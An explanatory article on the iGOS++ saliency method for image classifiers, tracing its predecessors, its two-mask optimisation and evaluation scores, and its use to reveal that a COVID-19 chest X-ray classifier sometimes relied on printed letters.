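# iGOS++: a saliency method for image classifiers and its use on COVID-19 chest X-rays

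## Saliency maps before iGOS++: from gradients to optimised masks, 2017 to 2020

iGOS++ is a method for explaining what an image classifier based a prediction on. Given a trained neural network and one picture, it searches for a small set of pixels that passes two tests. When a blur replaces those pixels, the prediction should collapse, and when they appear alone on a blurred background, it should come back. Saeed Khorram, Tyler Lawson and Fuxin Li of Oregon State University introduced the method in *iGOS++* (2020) and presented it in April 2021 at CHIL, a conference on machine learning and health. The name abbreviates "Integrated Gradient Optimized Saliency", and the plus signs mark it as the successor to I-GOS, which Li's group had published earlier in 2020.

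A classifier returns a label and a confidence without reasons, and it can get the label right from evidence that has little to do with the object. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found that one network's "chocolate sauce" prediction depended more on a spoon than on the jar of sauce next to it, probably because the training pictures with that label contained more spoons than jars. Such a mistake could matter much more in medicine, and iGOS++ showed that a COVID-19 classifier sometimes relied on letters printed on the X-ray.

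The usual tool for finding such cases is a saliency map (or heatmap), an image-sized map that scores how much each region mattered to the prediction.

Li had earlier received a $121,642 grant from the Future of Life Institute for *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*, a project on predicting when deep networks err. Marquart reported in *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (2017) that the work under the grant concerned confidence estimates and the detection of manipulated images. The I-GOS and iGOS++ papers credit a contract from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

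### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest saliency map for a deep network comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, which measures how quickly the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and when a network's confidence in its answer is already high, a tiny change may have no effect, even in a pixel that the answer depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan showed this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) with a one-variable network whose output rises in step with the input from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a gradient map would score the variable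 as irrelevant. Fong and Vedaldi added that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient can't explain its output for any particular image.

Some later methods that modify the gradient give crisper maps, but a crisper map may not reflect what the classifier has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained copy whose parameters were random. Some widely used methods gave maps that did not depend on the parameters or the training data, so those maps cannot help anyone find a fault in a model. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced similar-looking images.

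Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the input pixels. That layer holds a stack of small feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern at each place in a coarse grid. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, and discards negative values. The method is fast and specific to the class, but its output is no finer than the grid. On ResNet50, a standard classifier that takes images of 224×224 pixels, the grid is 7×7, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels, too large an area to pick out a tiger cat's stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that the map finds such a cat easily but is too coarse to reveal why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

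### The deletion and insertion scores

Comparing these methods requires a way to measure whether a map is correct. One way is to check whether the highlighted area falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) objected in *RISE* that this favours maps that match human judgement. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a correct map highlights the road and fails the test.

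Their alternative runs the network on altered copies of the picture. For the deletion score, one removes pixels in order of salience, most salient first, and plots the confidence against the fraction removed. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better, since removing the real evidence should make the confidence drop early. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 on the full picture and then 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 with 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels gone. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

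$$0.25\times\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2}+0.3+0.1+0.05+\tfrac{0}{2}\right)=0.225.$$

The insertion score instead starts from an image with almost no evidence in it, adds the most salient pixels first, and again takes the area under the confidence curve, so higher is better. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2020), which introduced I-GOS, gives the example of a Pomeranian that the classifier identified with full confidence. Blurring the top 3.4% of pixels on the I-GOS map cut that confidence to 4.8%, while revealing only the top 2.3% on a blurred background gave a confidence of 82.9%.

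"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with the corresponding pixel from a baseline image. A plain grey baseline creates sharp borders where it meets the original pixels, and these borders can influence the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that an oval patch revealed on a grey canvas may be classified as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred picture, but used constant grey for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Qi and colleagues found that this blur sometimes left enough of the picture for the network to recognise it, so they used a heavier blur for both scores. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

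The choice of baseline is a lasting weakness of the whole approach. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that confidence may fall simply because the network was not trained on such altered pictures. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion scores vary greatly from one baseline to another. Insertion scores varied less, because the starting picture is so unlike a photograph that the score favours whichever map restores familiar input fastest. Researchers still use both tests. *Saliency-R1* (2026), for instance, applies them to a model that gives text answers about images.

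Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced their own method, RISE, which applies thousands of random masks to the image and averages them, weighting each mask by the classifier's confidence on the masked image. RISE needs no access to the network's internals, but it takes about a minute per image.

### Fong and Vedaldi's mask optimisation

If a good map is one whose pixels destroy the prediction when removed, one can search for that map directly. Fong and Vedaldi did so a year before RISE. They put a mask $M$ over the picture $I_0$, a grid of values between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps a pixel and 0 replaces it with the baseline $\tilde I_0$. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, the masked picture is

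$$\Phi(I_0,M)=I_0\odot M+\tilde I_0\odot(1-M),$$

with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The search looks for the mask that minimises

$$f_c\big(\Phi(I_0,M)\big)+\lambda_1\lVert 1-M\rVert_1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M).$$

The first term is the network's score for class $c$ on the masked picture, which the search tries to lower. The second is a size penalty that adds up how much of the picture the mask removes. Without it, the best mask would remove everything. The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth patches over scattered dots. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties. After the search, the low values of $M$ mark the salient pixels.

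The smoothness term discourages adversarial masks, which break the prediction without showing what the network had used. The search finds such masks readily because neural networks are fragile, and small, carefully placed disturbances can wreck a prediction without touching anything a person would call evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask formed structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp marks to the sky and left the pole, the actual object, in place. Fong and Vedaldi also countered these masks with a blurred baseline, a coarse 28×28 mask enlarged to the size of the picture, and small random shifts of the picture during the search.

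They also described the opposite search, a "preservation game", which looks for the smallest part of the picture that keeps the score high, but their experiments concentrated on deletion.

The method made better maps than a single gradient, but it was slow. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps of gradient descent per picture, and Qi and colleagues, who allowed up to 500, measured run times of 14 to 17 seconds. The method could also settle on a bad mask. The score is a highly irregular function of the mask, with many valleys, and gradient descent uses only the slope at its current point, so it descends into a nearby valley and stays there. The finished mask for a picture of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, picked out a person, and the one for an impala picked out the grass.

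### I-GOS and the integrated gradient

Sundararajan and colleagues had already proposed a way to overcome the gradient's limitation of measuring only how the output changes near the input. Their integrated gradient averages the gradients at many points on the straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the distance between the two. In the one-variable example above, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. Used as a saliency map, however, the integrated gradient is diffuse, because the multiplication highlights any pixel that differs greatly from the baseline, such as a very black or very white one, whether or not it matters to the class.

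Qi and colleagues kept the averaging and used it to steer the mask search. The lowest point of an irregular landscape is usually unknown, but here it is known, at least for the first term. Setting the whole mask to zero turns the picture into the baseline, for which the class score is close to its minimum. The size penalty rules out that mask as an answer, but the search can still move in its direction. For example, a search might start at a point A, with a shallow valley C nearby and the baseline B outside the region the penalties permit. The ordinary gradient at A leads only to the bottom of C. Gradients averaged along the path from A to B also reflect the parts of the path where the score drops sharply, so they may carry the search past C to a better point within the permitted region.

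Qi and colleagues present this as speculation, and they have no proof that the procedure converges. They prove that on a quadratic function with its minimum at the baseline, the integrated gradient is a rescaled version of the ordinary gradient, so any advantage must come from the irregular shape of the functions that real networks compute.

The algorithm starts with a mask of all ones, so that nothing is removed, and repeats these steps:

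1. Enlarge the mask to the size of the picture by interpolation. A coarser mask gives a smoother map.
2. Scale the mask towards zero in 20 equal stages. At each stage, add fresh random noise to the picture, blend it with the baseline, and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the mask. Average the 20 gradients.
3. Add the ordinary gradients of the two penalties.
4. Choose the step length by line search: try a long step, check whether the full objective falls by enough, and shorten the step until it does or until it reaches a set minimum. Clip the mask values to between 0 and 1.

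Each round takes a lot of computation because it needs 20 gradients, so the method uses a line search to make as much progress as possible per round. The method took 13 rounds on average and about 6 seconds per picture, a bit over a third of the 2017 method's time. Grad-CAM takes less than one second.

### What I-GOS gained, and where it fell short

Qi and colleagues tested the methods on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. On ResNet50, I-GOS beat the 2017 method on both scores at every mask resolution.

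| Mask resolution | Deletion, Fong and Vedaldi | Deletion, I-GOS | Insertion, Fong and Vedaldi | Insertion, I-GOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0.226 | 0.161 | 0.600 | 0.663 |
| 14×14 | 0.156 | 0.139 | 0.596 | 0.639 |
| 28×28 | 0.115 | 0.106 | 0.556 | 0.599 |
| 112×112 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.509 | 0.594 |
| 224×224 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.496 | 0.585 |

I-GOS beat Grad-CAM by a much smaller margin. Grad-CAM scored 0.168 on deletion and 0.652 on insertion at 7×7, the only resolution it offers on this network. The main advantage of I-GOS is that it can also produce maps at higher resolutions.

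The best evidence that the integrated gradient itself helped is a comparison of the objective on VGG19, an older classifier, at 28×28. With the same penalties, I-GOS ended at a lower value than the 2017 method in all three settings tried (0.22 against 0.33 in one of them), as one would expect if it gets stuck less. At full resolution (224×224), the integrated gradient does not produce I-GOS's gain over the 2017 method without the added noise. When the noise is removed, the insertion score of I-GOS on VGG19 drops from 0.525 to 0.419, close to the 2017 method's 0.416, and its deletion score becomes slightly worse than that method's.

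The noise makes adversarial masks harder to find. On a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the mask made without noise covered only a small piece of each thin leg, perhaps because breaking the leg was enough to lower the classifier's confidence. With noise, the mask covered the whole length of the legs. Dropping the smoothness penalty affected the scores similarly, improving deletion slightly from 0.034 to 0.031 but reducing insertion to 0.371. This combination is typical of adversarial masks, which can disrupt a prediction without identifying pixels that support it. I-GOS also tended to fail when the classifier was wrong or had almost no confidence in the class. This limits its use as a diagnostic tool, because people often want wrong predictions explained.

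The same sign appears in the main results. As the I-GOS mask on ResNet50 gets finer, from 7×7 to 224×224, deletion improves from 0.16 to 0.04, but insertion worsens from 0.66 to 0.58. Qi and colleagues made little of the fall in insertion, because a coarse mask reveals a large piece of the image at a time, with its context, and so should score higher anyway. That is surely part of the explanation, but *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the Oregon State group's later review of its own work, attributes the fall to adversarial masks, which are easier to find when there are more mask values to adjust. The I-GOS results cannot separate the two effects. Either way, the I-GOS objective does not reward a mask for picking out pixels that suffice on their own. iGOS++ adds this as a second goal and optimises a second mask for it.

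## How iGOS++ works and how it performed on ordinary photographs, 2020 to 2021

A photograph of a tiger beetle, an insect with long, thin legs, shows why the second goal is needed. I-GOS can destroy the prediction by blurring a few points on each leg, which breaks the leg into pieces, but those points contain very little of the beetle. When only the top 6% of pixels on the I-GOS map are shown on a blurred background, the classifier's confidence in "tiger beetle" is 1.4%, according to the conference poster for *iGOS++*. The top 6% on the iGOS++ map include whole legs and give a confidence of 99.2%.

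Khorram and colleagues reasoned that a mask could easily pass one of the two tests by a trick but was unlikely to pass both that way.

### Two masks and their product

The obvious way to add the second goal is to keep the single mask of I-GOS and reward it for both tests at once. Khorram and colleagues tried this and got better results from two masks. iGOS++ searches for a deletion mask $M_x$ and an insertion mask $M_y$, and multiplies them pixel by pixel to get the final map, $M_{xy}=M_x\odot M_y$. With $\Phi$ blending picture and blur as before, the search minimises

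$$f_c\big(\Phi(I_0,M_x)\big)-f_c\big(\Phi(I_0,1-M_y)\big)+f_c\big(\Phi(I_0,M_{xy})\big)-f_c\big(\Phi(I_0,1-M_{xy})\big)+\lambda_1\lVert 1-M_{xy}\rVert_1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{BTV}(M_{xy}).$$

The term with $M_x$ is the class score after the pixels marked by the deletion mask are blurred, and the search lowers it. The next term uses $1-M_y$, which keeps the pixels marked by the insertion mask sharp and blurs the rest of the picture. Because this term has a minus sign, the search raises that score. The other two score terms apply the same deletion and insertion tests to the product of the masks, which is the map the user sees. Without them, $M_x$ and $M_y$ could each succeed on a different part of the picture, and the product would go untested. The size and smoothness penalties apply only to the product.

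Since low values mark salient pixels, a pixel counts as salient in the product if its value is low in either mask. Values of 0.2 and 0.5, for example, give a product of 0.1. If the second value is instead 1, which leaves the pixel unchanged, the product is still 0.2. A pixel is left out of the map only if its value is near 1 in both masks.

Khorram and colleagues overstate the novelty of iGOS++ by presenting earlier work as having studied only the removal of evidence. Fong and Vedaldi had already described the preservation game. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) also credit Dabkowski and Gal, who in 2017 trained a second network to produce masks that balance preserving the score against removing it. iGOS++ added the pair of linked masks and the BTV term in the formula, a new smoothness penalty explained below.

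### One round of the search

The deletion half of each round works as in I-GOS, averaging gradients over $S$ stages on the way to the blur.

The blur is the wrong destination for the insertion half, which has to raise the score. The picture known to have a high score is the original, so the path leads there instead. The averaged gradient is

$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\partial}{\partial M}\,f_c\Big(I_0\odot\big(1-\tfrac{s}{S}M\big)+\tilde I_0\odot\tfrac{s}{S}M\Big).$$

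The original's share of each pixel is $1-\tfrac{s}{S}M$. A pixel with a mask value of 0.8 is 20% original and 80% blur at $s=S$, and 60% original halfway along the path. The original's share approaches 100% as $s$ gets small.

Each round computes four of these averages, one for $M_x$, one for $M_y$, and one of each kind for their product. The rest of the round follows I-GOS, with two small changes. Only the averages for $M_x$ and $M_y$ include random noise, and the line search uses a different check.

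I-GOS checked whether the objective had fallen at the new mask, while iGOS++ checks whether its average along the path has fallen. Khorram and colleagues point out that an integrated gradient is the ordinary gradient of another function, the average score over the scaled copies of the mask. The new check therefore tests the function whose gradient the search follows.

### Bilateral total variation

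Ordinary total variation charges the same price for a jump in the mask wherever it occurs. On a thin leg this is unhelpful, because a good mask has to change sharply at the leg's edges and stay constant along its length. Bilateral total variation (BTV) makes the price depend on the picture:

$$\mathrm{BTV}(M)=\sum_{u}e^{-\nabla I(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla M(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta.$$

Here $\nabla M(u)$ is the change in the mask at pixel $u$ and $\nabla I(u)$ is the change in the picture there. The supplement to *iGOS++* sets $\sigma=0.01$ and $\beta=2$. Where the picture changes by 0.005, the weight is $e^{-0.25}\approx0.78$, which leaves most of the penalty in place. Where it changes by 0.02, the weight is $e^{-4}\approx0.018$, so the same jump in the mask is penalized about forty times less. The penalty is therefore much larger for a mask that stops partway along a leg than for one that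 stops at the leg's outline, where it is almost zero.

Because $\sigma$ is so small, the penalty acts only on nearly flat areas. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.02 is about five of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image file, and many textures vary by more than that.

### Scores on ImageNet

Khorram and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on 5,000 random ImageNet photographs with two classifiers.

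| Classifier and mask resolution | Deletion, I-GOS | Deletion, iGOS++ | Insertion, I-GOS | Insertion, iGOS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 7×7 | 0.161 | 0.181 | 0.663 | 0.733 |
| ResNet50, 28×28 | 0.106 | 0.093 | 0.599 | 0.728 |
| ResNet50, 224×224 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.585 | 0.726 |
| VGG19, 14×14 | 0.1213 | 0.1123 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| VGG19, 28×28 | 0.0899 | 0.0796 | 0.570 | 0.707 |
| VGG19, 224×224 | 0.0336 | 0.0344 | 0.525 | 0.654 |

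The insertion score improves in every row, and by a lot at the finer resolutions. At 224×224 on ResNet50, RISE scored 0.564 on insertion and the plain integrated gradient scored 0.292. The standard deviation of the iGOS++ insertion score was about 0.001, so chance variation is not a concern for gaps this large.

Khorram and colleagues claim superior performance at all resolutions, but their deletion scores include two exceptions. At 224×224 on VGG19, iGOS++ scores worse than I-GOS, though by too little to matter. At 7×7 on ResNet50, it scores worse than both I-GOS and Grad-CAM (0.168), and this gap is larger than any deletion gain in the table.

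The ResNet50 figures also help explain why insertion scores fall as the mask gets finer, which the I-GOS results left open. If fine masks scored lower only because they reveal less context around each pixel, iGOS++ should lose about as much as I-GOS. Between 7×7 and 224×224, however, I-GOS lost 0.079 and iGOS++ lost 0.007. Most of the I-GOS loss was therefore avoidable, which fits the explanation that its fine masks were adversarial. The VGG19 results are less clear, because iGOS++ lost 0.052 between 14×14 and 224×224, a little under half of what I-GOS lost.

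### Which parts of the method matter

Khorram and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method, one at a time, on ResNet50.

| Version | Deletion, 224×224 | Insertion, 224×224 | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GOS (deletion goal only) | 0.042 | 0.585 | 0.106 | 0.599 |
| Insertion goal only | 0.076 | 0.619 | 0.132 | 0.723 |
| Both goals, single mask | 0.032 | 0.618 | 0.204 | 0.510 |
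| iGOS++ without noise | 0.049 | 0.594 | 0.090 | 0.711 |
| iGOS++ with a fixed step size | 0.033 | 0.570 | 0.105 | 0.706 |
| iGOS++ without BTV | 0.025 | 0.674 | 0.081 | 0.683 |
| Full iGOS++ | 0.033 | 0.726 | 0.093 | 0.728 |

The evidence for using two masks is strongest at 28×28, where a single mask optimised for both goals is the worst version on both deletion and insertion. At 224×224, the single mask scores better than I-GOS on both measures, and it almost matches the insertion-only version on insertion while scoring much better on deletion. Khorram and colleagues' description of it as worse than optimising either goal alone therefore doesn't hold at that resolution.

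Two masks did better than one, even though the single mask pursues the goals directly. Khorram and colleagues compared the two versions at 28×28 by the final value of the deletion score minus the insertion score, averaged over 500 pictures. (These are the classifier's scores on the two masked pictures, not areas under curves.) Lower is better, and the two-mask version ended lower at all four penalty settings, for instance at −0.649 against −0.374, so the single mask was evidently getting stuck at a worse solution.

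At the heavier settings, both versions ended above zero. With $\lambda_1=10$ and $\lambda_2=20$, iGOS++ reached 0.158 and the single mask 0.346, so the picture with the evidence removed still scored higher on average than the evidence alone. A faint mask like this can still do well in the published tests, because deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the pixels and ignore the values in the map (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022, *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*).

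At full resolution, the second mask helps little without the noise and the line search. Removing the noise lowers the insertion score to 0.594, and replacing the line search with a fixed step size lowers it to 0.570, below I-GOS. At 28×28, neither change lowers the score by more than about 0.02. Removing BTV improves deletion but worsens insertion at both resolutions, the usual sign of adversarial masks. Because that comparison removes the whole term, it can't show how much of the benefit comes from smoothing in general and how much comes from adapting the smoothing to the image.

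### Sanity checks and adversarial images

iGOS++ also had to face the test that had embarrassed several gradient methods, in which a map should change when the network's parameters become random. It passes, though for a rather trivial reason. Randomising even one layer brings the class score close to zero, which leaves the search nothing to lower, and it returns its starting mask of almost all ones.

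A second check used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Khorram and colleagues trained a simple network on the correct labels until it was 100% accurate, trained another on random labels, and compared the maps. The maps looked clearly different, so the method was not just tracing the shape of the garment. This is better evidence than the first check, because both networks had learned something that a map could reflect, but the researchers compared the maps only by eye.

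Khorram and colleagues also made adversarial images, photographs with small pixel changes that cause VGG19 to classify them as a Persian cat. On the four examples shown, the iGOS++ maps for "Persian cat" made no visual sense. The insertion curve stayed low until almost every pixel was restored, whereas on the unaltered photographs it rose early. They concluded that a low insertion score is a good sign of an adversarial mask. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the images were adversarial, not the masks. An attack that spreads its changes over the whole image may need nearly the whole image to work, in which case even a correct map would produce a late rise.

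### Running time, weak predictions and access to the model

iGOS++ is slower than I-GOS, partly because each round needs four averaged gradients instead of one. The supplement to *iGOS++* reports 12 to 17 seconds per picture, against 1.5 seconds for I-GOS, though Qi and colleagues had measured about 6 seconds for I-GOS in their own tests. The example command for classifiers in the official code, which Lawsonty, khorrams and mingqiJ published as *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, uses 20 points per path and 20 rounds, or 80 gradients per round and 1,600 per picture. The method is fast enough for investigating a few pictures but probably too slow for routinely checking every prediction in a large system.

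iGOS++ also inherits the trouble that I-GOS had with weak predictions. According to XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, a page in a collection of explainable-AI tools, the method works badly when the classifier has very low confidence or is wrong, because it integrates gradients between the original and the baseline. The objective makes it easy to see why low confidence hurts. Both paths rely on the original having a high class score and the blur a low one. If both scores are low, the deletion path has nowhere to descend and the insertion path leads to a picture that is no better than its starting point. A confident mistake does not have this problem, so the explanation covers wrong predictions less well.

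The same page describes iGOS++ as assuming a "black-box model", and Khorram and colleagues use the term throughout. The term usually means that a method needs only the network's outputs. iGOS++ also needs gradients, which are computed by running the network backwards, so it can't be used by someone who can only send pictures to a company's server and read the labels that come back. In their own review of earlier work, they write that RISE and LIME, another method based on random masking, treat the model as a black box and therefore use no gradients. They can fairly claim, however, that iGOS++, unlike Grad-CAM, does not depend on a particular internal layer.

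### Scoring a method on what it optimises

A more serious weakness of the ImageNet results is that the tests measure almost the same two things that iGOS++ optimizes. The method looks for pixels that lower the class score when removed and raise it when shown alone. Both the method and the tests use a heavy blur to replace hidden pixels. A large gain in insertion over I-GOS, which does not optimize for insertion, should therefore be expected.

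*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes optimising the two scores as a natural way to make a saliency map, since they depend directly on what the network does when the picture changes. The main alternative to these scores at the time was the pointing game, which checks a map against the object that a person has marked. Khorram and colleagues shared Petsiuk and colleagues' objection to such tests, and added that this one requires the correct location even when the network has misclassified the picture. In an earlier project, the Oregon State group had relied on Excitation-BP, a gradient-based method with excellent pointing-game results, and found its maps unreliable. Objects tend to have strong edges, so a map that merely follows edges will usually highlight an object.

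These are good reasons to prefer deletion and insertion to the pointing game. Khorram and colleagues insist on reading the two scores together, since an adversarial mask can get a near-perfect deletion score and a mask that highlights irrelevant background can sometimes score well on insertion. But even together, the scores aren't an independent check on iGOS++, because it is built to optimise both.

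Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested the risks of direct optimisation with EQO, a method that searches for the pixel ranking with the best insertion score. EQO got the highest insertion scores of the methods compared, but its maps were fragmented and noisy. The researchers then identified the internal channels that supported the network's prediction on the intact picture, switched them off, and ran the insertion test again. On the convolutional networks, EQO kept about 79 to 82% of its score, so the revealed pixels were mostly producing the right answer through other channels. This form of EQO penalises area but has no smoothness penalty or deletion goal. iGOS++ has both safeguards, but an insertion score of 0.726 alone cannot rule out the same fault in iGOS++.

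*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a rival method called SEAMS, tested saliency methods more fairly by changing the filler that replaces removed pixels. It used two vision transformers, a newer kind of classifier. One test removed the least relevant pixels first and replaced them with a flat average colour, so that a good map keeps the confidence high for longer. iGOS++ did well, scoring 59.3 and 65.3 on the two networks, where the best competing scores, excluding SEAMS, were 61.9 and 65.3. The other test kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by noisy interpolation, which looks more like an ordinary photograph. Average confidence with iGOS++ was then 42.8% and 45.1%, in the middle of the methods compared. The plain integrated gradient did better, with 51.0% and 49.6%, although its insertion score in the 2020 tests was less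 than half that of iGOS++.

The change of filler may not explain the whole reversal, because the networks differ from those used in 2020 and results varied widely from picture to picture. But the large lead iGOS++ had on insertion did not carry over to a test it was not designed for.

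## The COVID-19 chest X-ray study and what other studies say about it, 2020 to 2026

The ImageNet tests of iGOS++ closely resemble the method's own objective. Khorram and colleagues also tried using it to find faults in a medical classifier, which is a more practical task. In 2020 the standard laboratory test for COVID-19 missed some infections, and X-rays were much cheaper than CT scans, so many researchers trained networks to recognise the disease from a chest X-ray.

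Khorram and colleagues trained such a network on 13,786 images from COVIDx, a public collection, and checked the result on its 1,572 validation images, which they kept out of training. Each image is labeled normal, COVID-19, or pneumonia from another cause.

### A printed "R"

In some cases the iGOS++ map highlighted a letter "R" printed on the X-ray. The letter was probably a laterality marker, which labels the left or right side of the body and has nothing to do with disease.

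The iGOS++ maps had a resolution of 32×32, compared with 8×8 for Grad-CAM. On the same images, Grad-CAM highlighted the chest area but no specific part of it, according to the Oregon State group's 2021 review.

Khorram and colleagues then altered the images to check whether the letter affected the classifier's prediction. In one case they revealed only the top 6% of pixels on a blurred chest X-ray, and the classifier chose COVID-19 with 43% confidence. It can choose a class with less than 50% confidence because it divides 100% among three classes.

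In the opposite test, blurring a small part of the picture, such as the highest-ranked 12% of pixels, was enough to undo a COVID-19 prediction. This is weaker evidence about the letter, because the blur probably hid some of the chest as well. At 32×32, 12% of the map is about 123 cells, and a printed letter would normally fill only a few of them.

In the third test, which did not depend on the saliency map, Khorram and colleagues took several X-rays that the classifier labeled normal when heavily blurred, and restored only the areas where a text detector had found writing. The classifier then labeled all of them COVID-19, including X-rays of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. This is the most direct evidence that the text could affect the prediction.

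### Removing the text and retraining

To remove the text, Khorram and colleagues ran CRAFT, a ready-made text-detection network, on every X-ray and filled the boxes it found by inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. They then retrained the classifier on the cleaned collection, which they called COVIDx++. They cleaned the validation images too, so each classifier was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on.

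| Measure (%) | Original images (COVIDx) | Text removed (COVIDx++) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.19 | 95.93 |
| Precision | 95.75 | 95.70 |
| Recall | 91.85 | 94.49 |
| F1 | 93.81 | 95.08 |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and F1 combines the two. The abstract of *iGOS++* claims a significant improvement in both precision and recall, but precision fell slightly while recall rose by 2.64 points. The gain in accuracy amounts to about 12 fewer errors, from roughly 76 to 64.

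Khorram and colleagues probably produced these figures with COVID-Next. They name COVID-Net, as does XAITK, but the code they link to is *COVID Next Pytorch*, a different network built on the ResNeXt50 architecture, with about a fifth as many parameters as COVID-Net. COVID-Next's developers reported 94.76% accuracy and 96.40% precision on an early version of the data, fairly close to the table's figures for the original images, while the original COVID-Net had 91.90% and 91.4%.

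COVID-Next's developers report macro averages, calculating precision and recall for each class and then averaging the three classes with equal weight. Khorram and colleagues describe the rise in recall as an improvement in detecting COVID-19, but if they kept the linked code's measures, the figure is an average over all three classes. A few COVID-19 images could then account for most of the rise. If recall changed only for COVID-19, it rose by about eight points in that class, which would be about eight images in a validation set with 100 COVID-19 cases.

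COVID-Next's developers wrote that the network lacked production-ready performance, and the repository *COVID Net* describes its models as research-stage and unsuitable for direct clinical diagnosis. iGOS++ therefore exposed the fault at a useful time, while the model was still in research.

### What the experiment leaves open

Khorram and colleagues chose the examples they show, and they call the fault occasional without counting how often it occurred. They could have measured this without any retraining, by running the original classifier on the cleaned validation images to see how many COVID-19 predictions depended on the text.

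The text test also needed a control. A heavily blurred X-ray with one sharp patch looks unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier might have switched to COVID-19 for any sharp patch of that size. Khorram and colleagues do not report testing a patch of shoulder or rib instead of the letter.

The retraining result is weaker still, because the paper reports only one figure for each dataset. Two networks trained on identical data usually differ a little, since training starts from random values and takes the images in random order. Khorram and colleagues also report each classifier's best F1 score on the validation set. Using the same images to pick the best point in training and to score it favours scores that are high partly by chance, and a gap of 12 images could easily be the difference between two such scores.

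Even without those problems, a difference of 12 images could be due to chance. Suppose the new classifier was right and the old one wrong on 36 images, and the reverse was true on 24. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 15% of the time.

The retraining still gives the study some support. A classifier trained with most of the text removed did at least as well as one trained with it, so the network didn't need the letters to get its high score. The small improvement also fits the view that the letters sometimes misled the classifier. But the retrained network may rely on another irrelevant cue instead. Khorram and colleagues show no iGOS++ maps for the retrained classifier and did not test it on X-rays from an outside hospital.

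### Where the COVIDx images came from

Other cues were available because COVIDx combined several collections, and an image's label was closely tied to its collection. Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, counted the patients in a version of similar size. All 8,851 normal patients and 6,012 of the 6,040 with other pneumonia came from one pneumonia dataset, while all 421 COVID-19 patients came from four other sources. A network could therefore separate COVID-19 from the rest almost perfectly by learning to recognise an image's source.

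Researchers call a cue a shortcut, or spurious feature, if it predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. A laterality marker can be a shortcut if hospitals use different lettering.

In the text test, writing from pneumonia patients' X-rays triggered a COVID-19 prediction. The likely cause depends on where those X-rays came from, and Khorram and colleagues do not give the source of each example. In the version that Trivedi and colleagues counted, 28 pneumonia patients came from the same source as 289 of the COVID-19 patients. If the examples came from those 28 patients, their lettering may have resembled the lettering on the COVID-19 images, which the network could have learned as a shortcut. If they came from the large pneumonia dataset, the network is less likely to have learned to link their lettering to COVID-19, and the sharp patch itself is a more likely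 cause.

About three months before *iGOS++* appeared, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reported in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that COVID-19 classifiers relied on such markers. Khorram and colleagues describe their own finding as a surprise and do not cite this paper. DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital, a mixture much like those used to train popular classifiers. Their saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted laterality markers, arrows and other annotations, and the edges of the image.

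They then ran a kind of control that the iGOS++ study lacks, swapping the laterality markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one and comparing the effect with that of swapping random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the prediction significantly more. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the network was using how hospitals position patients.

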